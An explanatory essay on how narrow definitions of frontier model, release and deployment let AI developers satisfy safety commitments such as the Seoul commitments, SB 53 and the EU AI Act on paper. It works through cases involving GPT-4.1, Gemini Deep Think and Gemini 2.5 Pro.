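# How narrow definitions let AI safety commitments be met on paper

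## What a safety commitment consists of and how a definition can empty it

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company or a government to address the risks of artificial intelligence. A developer might promise to let outside experts test a new model before customers can use it, or to hold the model back if the tests go badly. Most of these promises began as voluntary, and several now have some legal force.

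Nearly all AI safety commitments concern "frontier models", roughly the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Many take effect on "deployment" or "release", roughly when a model becomes available for use. Each commitment defines these terms in its own way. A developer that gets to choose the definitions can sometimes meet every requirement without reducing the danger the commitment was meant to address.

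### The main commitments since 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight promises, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists. The companies would red-team their models, which means having people attack them to find weaknesses, and guard unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) against theft. They would also publish a report on each significant new model, usually called a model card or system card, covering its safety tests, its limitations and its effects on matters such as fairness. Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered the announcement notable because it explicitly targeted frontier models.

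Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the promises as a bridge to government action. These companies made nearly the same commitments as the first group, but the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* set a different standard for which of their models counted. Both groups intended their promises to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

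The same month, Anthropic published the first safety framework, called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A safety framework is a company's own published policy that ties thresholds of dangerous capability to safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally defined levels of capability, named the protections each level called for, and committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

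Safety frameworks became an international expectation on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits the companies to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later. METR, the nonprofit that introduced the idea of such frameworks, found in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that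 twelve developers had published one by December 2025.

The newest of the main commitments is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, which came out of a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Counts of its signatories differ because it stayed open for signature. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a day later, lists nine governments and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined, and Sakana AI no longer appeared. The signatories promise, with various qualifications, to support outside evaluation and to share warnings of serious incidents.

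Legislators have built on the companies' frameworks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI puts similar obligations on the companies that sign it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points out that these rules leave most of the substance to the companies. The wording of a framework is therefore now both a promise to the public and a large part of what the law holds the company to.

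### Five parts of a promise

A commitment of this kind has five working parts. The *scope* fixes which models, companies or uses it covers. The *trigger* is the event, such as a release, that brings a duty into force. The *threshold* is the level of capability or risk above which the developer owes extra safeguards. The *duty* is whatever the developer then has to do. The fifth part is the *interpreter*, the party who decides what the other four mean in a given case. Put together, they make one conditional sentence:

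> If the model is in scope, the trigger occurs, and the model meets the threshold, the developer must perform the duty unless an exception applies.

That sentence leaves out the interpreter, whoever decides whether each "if" is true, so the role is easy to overlook. The table applies the scheme to two real promises: the reporting promise of July 2023, and a rule from OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in the version METR excerpted in 2025.

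| Part | White House promise to report on models | OpenAI's rule for "High" capability |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Generative models stronger overall than the current industry frontier | "Covered systems" |
| Trigger | A significant new public release | Deployment |
| Threshold | None beyond the scope clause | Abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm |
| Duty | Publish a report on tests, limits and societal risks | Have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |
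| Interpreter | Nobody named, so in practice the company | OpenAI |

Conditional commitments do sometimes work as intended. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra had met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, and the framework therefore required stronger safeguards.

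A developer can keep a conditional promise either by doing the duty or by making one of the "if" clauses false. The second way is legitimate in itself and often what everyone hoped for, as when a company avoids both the danger and the duty by deciding not to release a dangerous model. But some ways of making an "if" clause false change only the vocabulary. If the promise covers only "releases" and the same model reaches the same users as a "preview" or "update", the developer has kept its word without reducing the risk. This is *re-description*, which means giving a product, event or result another name so that a commitment no longer applies to it. It works through *carve-outs*, wording that excludes some cases from a commitment, either openly as an exception or implicitly through a definition.

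The duty can shrink too, since a developer that owes "a report" can publish a thin one. But the interpreter probably has most of the room for manoeuvre, because whoever holds that role can reinterpret all the other parts. Under the Seoul text, companies should continue developing and deploying a model that has reached a threshold only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below it, so the companies themselves make the judgement. Outsiders have trouble checking such judgements. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, found the commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them. A company that adopted every competitor's best practice would have scored 54%, three times the median. The frameworks have since grown fuller, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*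 (2026) found that they sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

### How small exclusions add up

A single carve-out rarely looks alarming, so reading clauses one at a time can mislead. The following calculation, which uses invented numbers, shows how.

Suppose that developers make 100 releases in a year that the public would have good reason to worry about. For the duty to apply, a release has to pass four conditions: the model is in scope, the event counts as a trigger, the model meets the threshold, and no exception applies. Suppose also that each condition keeps 80% of the worrying cases, and that the conditions are independent, so that passing one makes a release neither more nor less likely to pass another. The share that remains is

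0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

The duty applies to about 41 of the 100 releases, although no single condition excludes more than a fifth. To cover 80% of releases, drafters would need each condition to keep about 95%.

This result depends considerably on the assumption that the conditions are independent. Out of 100 releases, 80 remain if all four conditions exclude the same 20, but only 20 remain if each excludes a different 20. Real texts presumably fall somewhere between, and nobody has measured where. There is reason to think the independent figure overstates how many releases they cover. It treats exclusions as random, but a developer can look for one that suits a particular model, and needs only one of the four. Developers have the most reason to look when the duty is most burdensome, which tends to be the case for the most dangerous models.

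### Breach, rewriting and fair exceptions

Narrowing a definition is one of several ways a developer can fail to provide a safeguard it promised, and the others call for different remedies. Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, has promised that outside experts will test every new frontier model for two weeks before release.

- **Re-description.** Larkfield opens a new model to two million customers, calls it a "research preview", and skips the tests on the ground that a preview is not a release.
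- **Open breach.** Larkfield announces the release of a new frontier model and simply does not have it tested.
- **Rewriting.** In March Larkfield amends its policy so that the tests may follow a release by up to 90 days, and announces the amendment. In April it releases a model, with the tests to come.
- **Fair exception.** Larkfield's promise exempts security patches that leave a model's abilities unchanged. It finds a flaw that exposes users' data and repairs it the same afternoon.

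Customers get an untested model in the first three cases, but outsiders see something different in each. After an open breach, they can see that the company's conduct contradicts the text, as when signatories missed the Seoul deadline. Gallagher reports that xAI's first framework, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and that a more complete one followed six months late. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as it stood in December 2025, lists six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had published no framework. But the Seoul text applies only to frontier AI, so a signatory whose models trail the leaders could argue that its models fall outside the definition and that it needed no framework.

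When a company openly rewrites a commitment, critics can also see the change and object, which is harder when the text stays the same and its meaning shifts. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which, as Gallagher recounts, dropped the core commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, wrote the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said so in its text. That is a fair answer to a charge of breach, but it also amounts to a concession that the promise was weaker than many readers thought. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the document, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, which critics can compare.

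A company can also revise its safety framework without weakening it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra had come near the critical threshold. Two weeks later, the company declared that the model had met the threshold, which suggests that the revision was not a way to avoid that declaration, even if its timing might look suspicious.

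An exception is fair when the cases it excludes don't pose the danger the promise was meant to address. In the July 2023 commitments, for example, the companies promised watermarks or similar marks so that people could tell when sound or images came from AI, but exempted content that is readily recognisable as artificial, such as the default voices of AI assistants. This exemption is fair because people already know that a voice assistant is a machine. It would become less fair if someone stretched "readily recognisable" to cover voices that listeners mistake for human ones.

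Some real cases are harder to classify. Gallagher divides the companies' failures into evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them. Under "ignoring", she includes xAI's release of a coding model whose test score broke the company's own honesty limit. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. If we take that defence at face value, the dispute is about the limit's scope, and the case belongs with re-description. Whether a company has broken a rule or read it narrowly can therefore depend on whether it offered an interpretation of the rule.

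### Why some exclusions have to stay

A good commitment can have exceptions. If Larkfield had promised two weeks of outside tests for every change to every model, its users would have waited two weeks for the security patch. Promises that cover everything take a great deal of time and money, much of which does not improve safety.

Companies may also refuse to sign a commitment that settles a question they disagree on. Ee and O'Brien noted that the commitments seven companies signed in July 2023 left out how the companies would decide whether to let the public download their models, and they counted this among the notable omissions. Meta had already released some of its most advanced models this way, while most of the other signatories were reluctant to do so and sometimes cited the risk of misuse. Ee and O'Brien found the lack of consensus unsurprising. A text that settled the question either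 way might well have lost a signatory.

Another invented example illustrates that trade. Suppose a strict text covers every worrying release by its signatories, but only a third of developers sign it. If all developers make equally many such releases, the text covers 33% of them. A looser text that covers 60% of its signatories' worrying releases, and that 90% of developers sign, covers 54% of the total. But if the looser text's exclusions compound until it covers only 41% of its signatories' worrying releases, as in the earlier calculation, it covers 37% of the total, only four percentage points more than the strict text.

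Soft wording does not guarantee signatures. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, even though it set no shared risk limits.

Strict commitments also put pressure on the people who interpret them. Karnofsky, quoted by Gallagher, said that Anthropic's earlier policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If the company had found that a model crossed certain thresholds, the policy could have forced it to slow down while its competitors kept building. The stricter the commitment, the more a company stands to gain from interpreting a threshold so that its model has not reached it. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure, though he was judging his own company.

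## Which models a commitment covers

Most of the main commitments apply only to the strongest models. A developer therefore has to compare its new model with a reference point to find out whether a commitment requires tests or a report, and different commitments use different reference points.

### Three definitions of the frontier

The White House commitments of July 2023 cover generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". They list GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. For the eight companies that joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The Seoul commitments of 2024 define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose AI that can handle many kinds of task and whose abilities "match or exceed" those of the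 most advanced models.

Small differences in wording change which models these clauses cover. "More powerful than" excludes a model that only equals the leader, which "match or exceed" includes. Three days after the July announcement, the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2023), pointed out that the promises would not apply to any system as capable as GPT-4 or less so, and probably not to narrower systems that lacked its breadth. The word "overall" excludes the narrower systems, because a model could lead the world at hacking and still fall short on average. "Produced" in the September text seems to count models that a company has built but never released, so a signatory with a stronger model in its own laboratory could release a new flagship that the commitment doesn't cover.

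This example returns to Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, and assumes for simplicity that a single score can measure a model's overall ability. A rival has the best model on the market, which scores 100, and Larkfield's best scores 90. Larkfield then releases four models, one after another, while the rival releases nothing.

| Model | Overall score | July 2023 text | September 2023 text | Seoul text |
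|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield 1 | 95 | Out | In | Out |
| Larkfield 2 | 100 | Out | In | In |
| Larkfield 3 | 110 | In | In | In |
| Larkfield 4, smaller, but the best yet at hacking | 105 | Out | Out | Arguable |

The July text covers one model, the September text three, and the Seoul text two or possibly three. Larkfield 4 may well be the most worrying of them, and only the Seoul text could be read to include it, because that text lacks the word "overall". The September text covers the most models here mainly because Larkfield started behind its rival. For the company that already leads the market, the July and September tests are nearly equivalent. If Larkfield had an unreleased model that scored 120, the September text would cover none of the four.

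The word "current" in the July text is also ambiguous. If it refers to the frontier in July 2023, the text covers all four of Larkfield's models, provided they all beat GPT-4. If it refers to the frontier on the day of each release, the text covers only Larkfield 3. The list of named models suggests a fixed threshold, but people usually take "frontier" to mean something that moves. The gap between these readings has grown every year. By 2026 a fixed threshold would cover almost any serious general-purpose model, including many cheap ones, while a moving threshold would cover only models that beat all earlier ones.

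### Lines drawn in computation and revenue

Legislators in California and the European Union have tried to avoid such comparisons by counting the arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and there is less to argue about than with "powerful". A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

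California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a report when deploying it. Only large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates, must also publish a safety framework. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly, written before the final text, described the bill as narrower than its vetoed predecessor and aimed at the largest developers of the most powerful models. The revenue threshold exempts small companies from the framework requirement, but also a start-up that has raised billions from investors and has nothing to sell yet.

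The EU AI Act of 2024 sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. Above it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which gives the developer extra safety duties. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. Computation serves mostly as a first estimate of whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones, which is the Act's underlying test and is close to the Seoul wording. The 400-billion-parameter model above would be at more than three times the EU's threshold and about a third of California's.

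Both laws also need a rule for when a changed model counts as new. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treated any further development by the original developer after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's life. The developer therefore keeps its duties through each update and gains little by calling a change an update. A different company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in the example above. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with a little extra training, uses far less than that. SB 53 requires a new report for a version that the developer has "substantially modified", but does not define the phrase.

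Counting operations works best when ability rises in step with training, but it doesn't always, for at least three reasons. One is distillation, where a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Suppose the small model has 20 billion parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens, of which the large model wrote one trillion. Training takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Under a recital to the EU Act, the computation used to generate training data also counts, which adds roughly 0.8 × 10²⁴ at two operations per parameter per token. The total of 2 × 10²⁴ is a fifth of the EU's threshold and a fiftieth of California's, although the small model may have picked up much of the large one's skill.

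Later training can also produce gains out of proportion to the compute it uses. Both laws count that compute toward their thresholds, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". A developer might add 5% to a model's training compute and get a much better model that is still far below the threshold.

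Finally, a model can do better on hard problems if it spends more computation on each answer. Neither law's training count includes this computation, so a developer could make a product considerably stronger without changing the count.

### GPT-4.1 and the stronger models beside it

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. The company argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025).

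This defence is a respectable reading of the July 2023 promise, which OpenAI had signed, if the frontier moves as new models are released. Other models, including OpenAI's own o1, were better at hard reasoning problems, and few people would have called GPT-4.1 the strongest model overall. The comparison OpenAI chose was a little convenient, because the July text compares new models with "currently released" ones, and o3 and o4-mini came out two days after GPT-4.1. If the frontier is fixed at July 2023, the defence fails, because GPT-4.1 was clearly stronger than GPT-4 and OpenAI therefore owed a report.

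Critics could also point to how much GPT-4.1 improved on GPT-4o. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* puts the gain at 21.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. That is a large improvement for customers who switched, and coding skill has some bearing on hacking skill.

The missing report is less worrying if its purpose was to assess catastrophic risks. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that neither model reached its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, and a model that is weaker in those areas would probably not reach it either. But the July promise also called for reports on limitations, bias and the results of adversarial testing. Being less capable doesn't make a model safer in these respects. It can be easier to trick into giving harmful help,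 or more prone to unfair answers, and tests of the stronger model won't reveal that.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the model underneath

OpenAI said GPT-4.1, a new model, was below the frontier, and this was disputed. Ten months later, a question arose over whether a Google product at the frontier counted as a new model.

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models explore several hypotheses in parallel before answering. On 12 February 2026, Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think for subscribers to its most expensive plan (9to5Google, 2026). The upgraded version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think* compares this with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but the previous Deep Think, for which Google had reported 45.1%, is a closer comparison. Deep Think improved less on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic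 knowledge and reasoning, where its score rose from 41.0% to 48.4%.

Google published no safety results with the upgrade. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator, collected the reactions in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said it "seems nuts" to skip the system card after such a jump. He also worried about incentives, since disclosing risks attracts scrutiny that a company can escape by disclosing nothing. By Mowshowitz's account, Google corrected an initial statement, then took the position that the added capability did not technically trigger its safety framework's requirements, but that it had run additional safety tests anyway and would share them soon.

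Google's position has some merit. Subscribers reached the earlier Deep Think by choosing Gemini 3 Pro and switching the mode on, which makes it look like a setting. However, Google had given the previous generation's version its own model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought critics were missing the point, because anyone willing to pay for enough computation could already build something stronger than Deep Think out of existing models. He thought developers should measure what a model can do when, say, $1,000 of computation is spent on a question. If Google had done that for Gemini 3 Pro, releasing Deep Think would probably not have changed the safety assessment much.

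Mowshowitz replied that working out how to use the computation well is a large part of the work, so a product that does it for the user makes dangerous abilities easier to reach. He thought that if Google's method was noticeably better than what outsiders could build, it needed its own tests, and if it wasn't, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with it from the start. His argument seems right, and it is compatible with most of what Brown said.

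But the argument rested on a factual mistake. According to Mowshowitz, the upgraded Deep Think was running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model that Google announced only afterwards. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on the same puzzles without the Deep Think mode. So of the 53.5 points between Gemini 3 Pro and the upgraded Deep Think, the new model accounts for 46 and the mode adds 7.5. Because the product kept the name "Gemini 3" when its underlying model changed, outsiders who went by the name were debating whether extra computation needs extra tests, even though most of the gain had come from the new model.

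Google DeepMind published safety results a week after the upgrade, in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which its *Model cards* page dates to 19 February. Google had run a full evaluation, mostly in Deep Think mode, and found that the model reached none of the company's critical capability levels, the thresholds at which Google would owe stronger safeguards. In cybersecurity, Deep Think did considerably worse than the plain model once Google accounted for the cost of the computation. Results in other areas improved. The average score on a set of AI research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27 times the human reference, and the model almost always solved three tests of situational awareness (roughly, how well it understands its own circumstances) that no earlier model had solved consistently.

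These results support Google's view that the upgrade was safe to release, but they give less support to the view that its framework did not require the tests. In the same card, Google says it evaluates models at regular intervals and "when a significant capability jump is detected". A rise from 45.1% to 84.6% looks like such a jump, although solving puzzles is quite different from building weapons.

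Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a more detailed test. Version 3.1, published on 17 April, requires a further full assessment of a later version of a model if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Version 3.0 was still in force in February, so version 3.1 did not bind Google then, but the February upgrade would surely have met the condition on performance. The condition on Google's belief is harder to apply from outside. A company confident in its earlier safety case could conclude that the case still held after even a very large gain, and it would not have to do a new assessment.

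That condition has a practical purpose. Without a filter of this kind, a small improvement in translation might trigger a full round of tests for weapons-related capabilities. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research institute GovAI, welcomes the new process because it makes clearer when and how Google reassesses new versions. But if Google regards its tests as voluntary in a case like Deep Think, it can also choose when to publish the results, or whether to run the tests next time.

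### Defining scope by what has changed

OpenAI had tried another approach the day after it released GPT-4.1. The version of its Preparedness Framework dated 15 April 2025 applied to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards did not already address. It gave four kinds of example:

- every frontier model that OpenAI planned to deploy externally;
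- AI agents, including important ones for internal use only, that substantially advanced the frontier;
- significant changes in how people could use an existing model, such as new features or the release of its weights;
- incremental updates or distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

This rule is much better than asking whether a model is the best in the industry. It can cover a small distilled model, however little computation went into it, and an old model with a powerful new feature. OpenAI also committed to testing with the most capable settings available, which partly meets Brown's proposal. The rule would probably have covered an upgrade like Deep Think, whether it was called a model, an update or a mode.

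GPT-4.1 is a less certain case. It improved significantly at coding, but OpenAI had designed it for coding, so the gain was hardly unexpected. Read literally, the fourth example covers only unexpected gains, which is probably not what the drafters wanted. The general rule would not clearly have covered GPT-4.1 either, because o3 and o4-mini stayed below "High". Even if the commitment had covered GPT-4.1, OpenAI would not necessarily have had to publish a report, since it promised to publish its results only for "major deployments".

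Under a footnote, models distilled or fine-tuned from a parent model that had not crossed the "High" threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there was reason to believe that capability had increased significantly. This default is sensible for most small models, and it does not exempt models derived from a parent that had crossed the threshold.

The rule still left much to judgement because it set no numerical thresholds for "plausible", "substantial" or "significant", and a group of OpenAI's own leaders decided doubtful cases. OpenAI promised to run its standard automated tests on every covered model, but whether a model was covered depended on how capable it was, which the tests were supposed to reveal. Somebody therefore had to make an informed guess before testing. If they wrongly guessed that a model wasn't covered, the tests that could have revealed the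 mistake might never have been run.

Google's 2026 framework addresses part of this problem with a lightweight preliminary check. After a round of further training, Google compares the model's general benchmark results, size and other features with those of an earlier version to decide whether a full assessment is necessary. A gain that comes only from using more computation when the model runs involves no new training, so it would not by itself trigger this check. However, Google commits to using appropriate amounts of such computation in its full evaluations.

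Whether an update counts as minor depends on which earlier version it is compared with. Suppose a developer updates a model five times, each update makes it 8% better on some measure, and anything under 10% counts as minor. If the developer compares each version with the one just before it, every update counts as minor, although the model ends up 47% better (1.08⁵ ≈ 1.47). Google's framework avoids this by comparing each new version with the last one that went through a full assessment, so small gains add up until they count. OpenAI's 2025 rule did not name a baseline for incremental updates.

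## What counts as releasing a model

Even when a commitment covers a model, the developer may have to do very little for months, because most duties begin only when it "deploys" or "releases" the model. Developers usually expand access to a new model in stages, so they have some choice about which stage to call the release.

### From the laboratory to general sale

Researchers first train a model and test it inside the company. Employees may then use it for their own work, such as writing code. Next, a few trusted testers, such as security experts or a government institute, may check it for dangers. The developer may then let selected customers use it, a stage usually known as limited access. After that, the developer may open the model to everybody as an "experimental" version or a "research preview", and finally sell it as a finished product, which the industry calls general availability.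 Developers often skip or merge stages.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 do not define "deploy". Signatories promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promise to report the model's capabilities and limitations publicly, and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its risks. In the copy that AGORA reproduces, neither of the last two promises has a deadline.

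California's SB 53 defines deploying a frontier model as letting a third party use, modify or copy it, or build it into other software (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Access doesn't count if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The company must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the model, and a large developer must include a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law makes no exception for previews or small groups of customers.

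SB 53 also imposes some duties before release. A large developer's safety framework must address catastrophic risks from "internal use", and the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The public cannot obtain them through a records request.

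The main trigger for duties under the EU AI Act is "placing on the market", which means supplying a model for the first time for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, as well as models that exist solely for scientific research. According to a recital, purely internal use generally doesn't count as placing on the market either, if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. One duty can begin earlier, because a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's computation threshold.

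The table applies these rules to a large developer whose model is in scope of all three texts.

| Stage | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | Risk assessment "as appropriate" | Duties on internal use, if testing counts as use | Mostly exempt, apart from notification |
| Staff use | Unclear whether this is deployment | Duties on internal use | Usually not on the market |
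| Trusted testers | Unclear | Not deployment if the main purpose is evaluation | Usually exempt as testing |
| Limited access | Probably deployment | Deployment, so a public report is due | Probably on the market |
| Public preview | Deployment in the ordinary sense | Deployment | On the market, even if free |
| General availability | Deployment | Deployment | On the market |

The texts agree about the last two stages and are least clear about the middle ones. SB 53's exclusion for evaluation is sensible, because without it a developer would have to publish a report on its model before sending the model to outside experts, whose findings should go into that report. But the same access can serve two purposes. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, gives a new model to fifty banks so that they can find flaws in their own software, and asks each bank for a weekly note on how the model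 behaved. The banks are then using the model while Larkfield evaluates it. Whether this counts as a release under the law depends on the primary purpose, but the law doesn't specify whose purpose.

### The "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known dispute about the meaning of release concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. According to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google made the model available to the public free of charge on 25 March 2025. Google advertised that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but it published no safety results.

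On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). A day later, according to PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card because it considered the model an "experimental" release.

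Google published the card on 16 April, when it reissued the model as a "Preview", 22 days after the public got access. PauseAI describes the two versions as essentially the same. The six-page card did not mention any outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to unnamed "third party external testers". A longer report followed in late June, about three months after the model became public.

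Google planned that second delay. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company said it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, with the next one due after the 2.5 series reached general availability. In Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, worried that this might leave out later versions fine-tuned for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity. Such versions can behave quite differently from the original model.

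Nothing in the Seoul text supports the "experimental" argument. The commitments apply to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and calling a model experimental doesn't change what it can do. "Deploy" is undefined, but letting anyone in the world use a model is deployment in any ordinary sense. Google has itself used "release" this way. A footnote to Google DeepMind's list of model cards says that Gemini 2.0 Pro "was released as an experimental model only". The list has no card for that model, so a developer that never moves a model beyond the experimental stage may never publish a card for it.

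There is still a reasonable case for treating trial versions differently. A developer may change such a model every week, so a long report could be out of date before many people had read it, although the model in this case apparently changed very little between March and April. Users who see the word "experimental" know to expect errors. These are good reasons to publish a short, provisional report first, but not to publish nothing, especially about dangerous abilities, because someone who wants help with an attack will not mind that the model is unfinished.

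Google had a better defence, which was that the commitments set no deadline for publication. It said that it had tested the model before release, as the Seoul commitments required, and it did eventually publish a card. Even PauseAI accuses Google of breaking only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment. It alleges an explicit breach of a different promise, to explain whether outsiders such as governments take part in the assessment. Nolan and Kahn had asked Google whether the British and American government institutes took part, and had received no answer. This charge seems stronger, because the words "if at all" allow a company to say that no government took part, but not to leave the question unanswered.

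The White House commitments of July 2023 applied more clearly to Google's model, because they called for reports on significant new "public releases". Free access for everybody is surely a public release, and Nolan and Kahn thought that the model was almost certainly in scope. But those commitments didn't set a deadline for the reports either. OpenAI also used this latitude, publishing the system card for Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks, weeks after customers first got access.

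The UK government, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, could have said which reading was correct. On 2 July 2025 a parliamentary question asked what assessment the technology secretary had made of Google's compliance in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 7 July answer from Feryal Clark, a minister, in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), did not say whether Google had complied. She wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", that its AI Security Institute was in discussions with all major developers, and that it welcomed a framework Google had recently published.

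In late August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, to commit to a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the outside testers and give the exact dates of their tests. Nolan reported Google's reply that it was fulfilling its public commitments. It said its models undergo safety checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that this was true of Gemini 2.5.

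Google named the institute in its reply, five months after release, but did not say when the institute had received the model. The date matters because tests that began after 25 March could have helped Google improve later versions, but could not have influenced the decision to let the public use this one.

If SB 53 had been in force and the model's training had exceeded the law's computation threshold, the law would have settled most of this by requiring Google to provide a report by 25 March. A free product that anyone could use for anything is hard to describe as primarily for evaluation, though Google might have argued that it was, since developers want feedback on experimental releases.

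### Access for selected customers

The lawmakers' definition would have covered Gemini 2.5 Pro from its first day. It would not cover a model that only some customers can use, which is how developers began to release their strongest models in 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was limiting its Mythos Preview model to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic was the first AI company to restrict a new model this way.

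Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Carbon. It announced the model on 28 October as its strongest (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*), but at first only selected cybersecurity defenders could use it, through the Fairwind Program. Google planned to open it more widely "as soon as possible", after gathering feedback and improving its safeguards (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). Thirteen days after the first announcement, on 10 November, it announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

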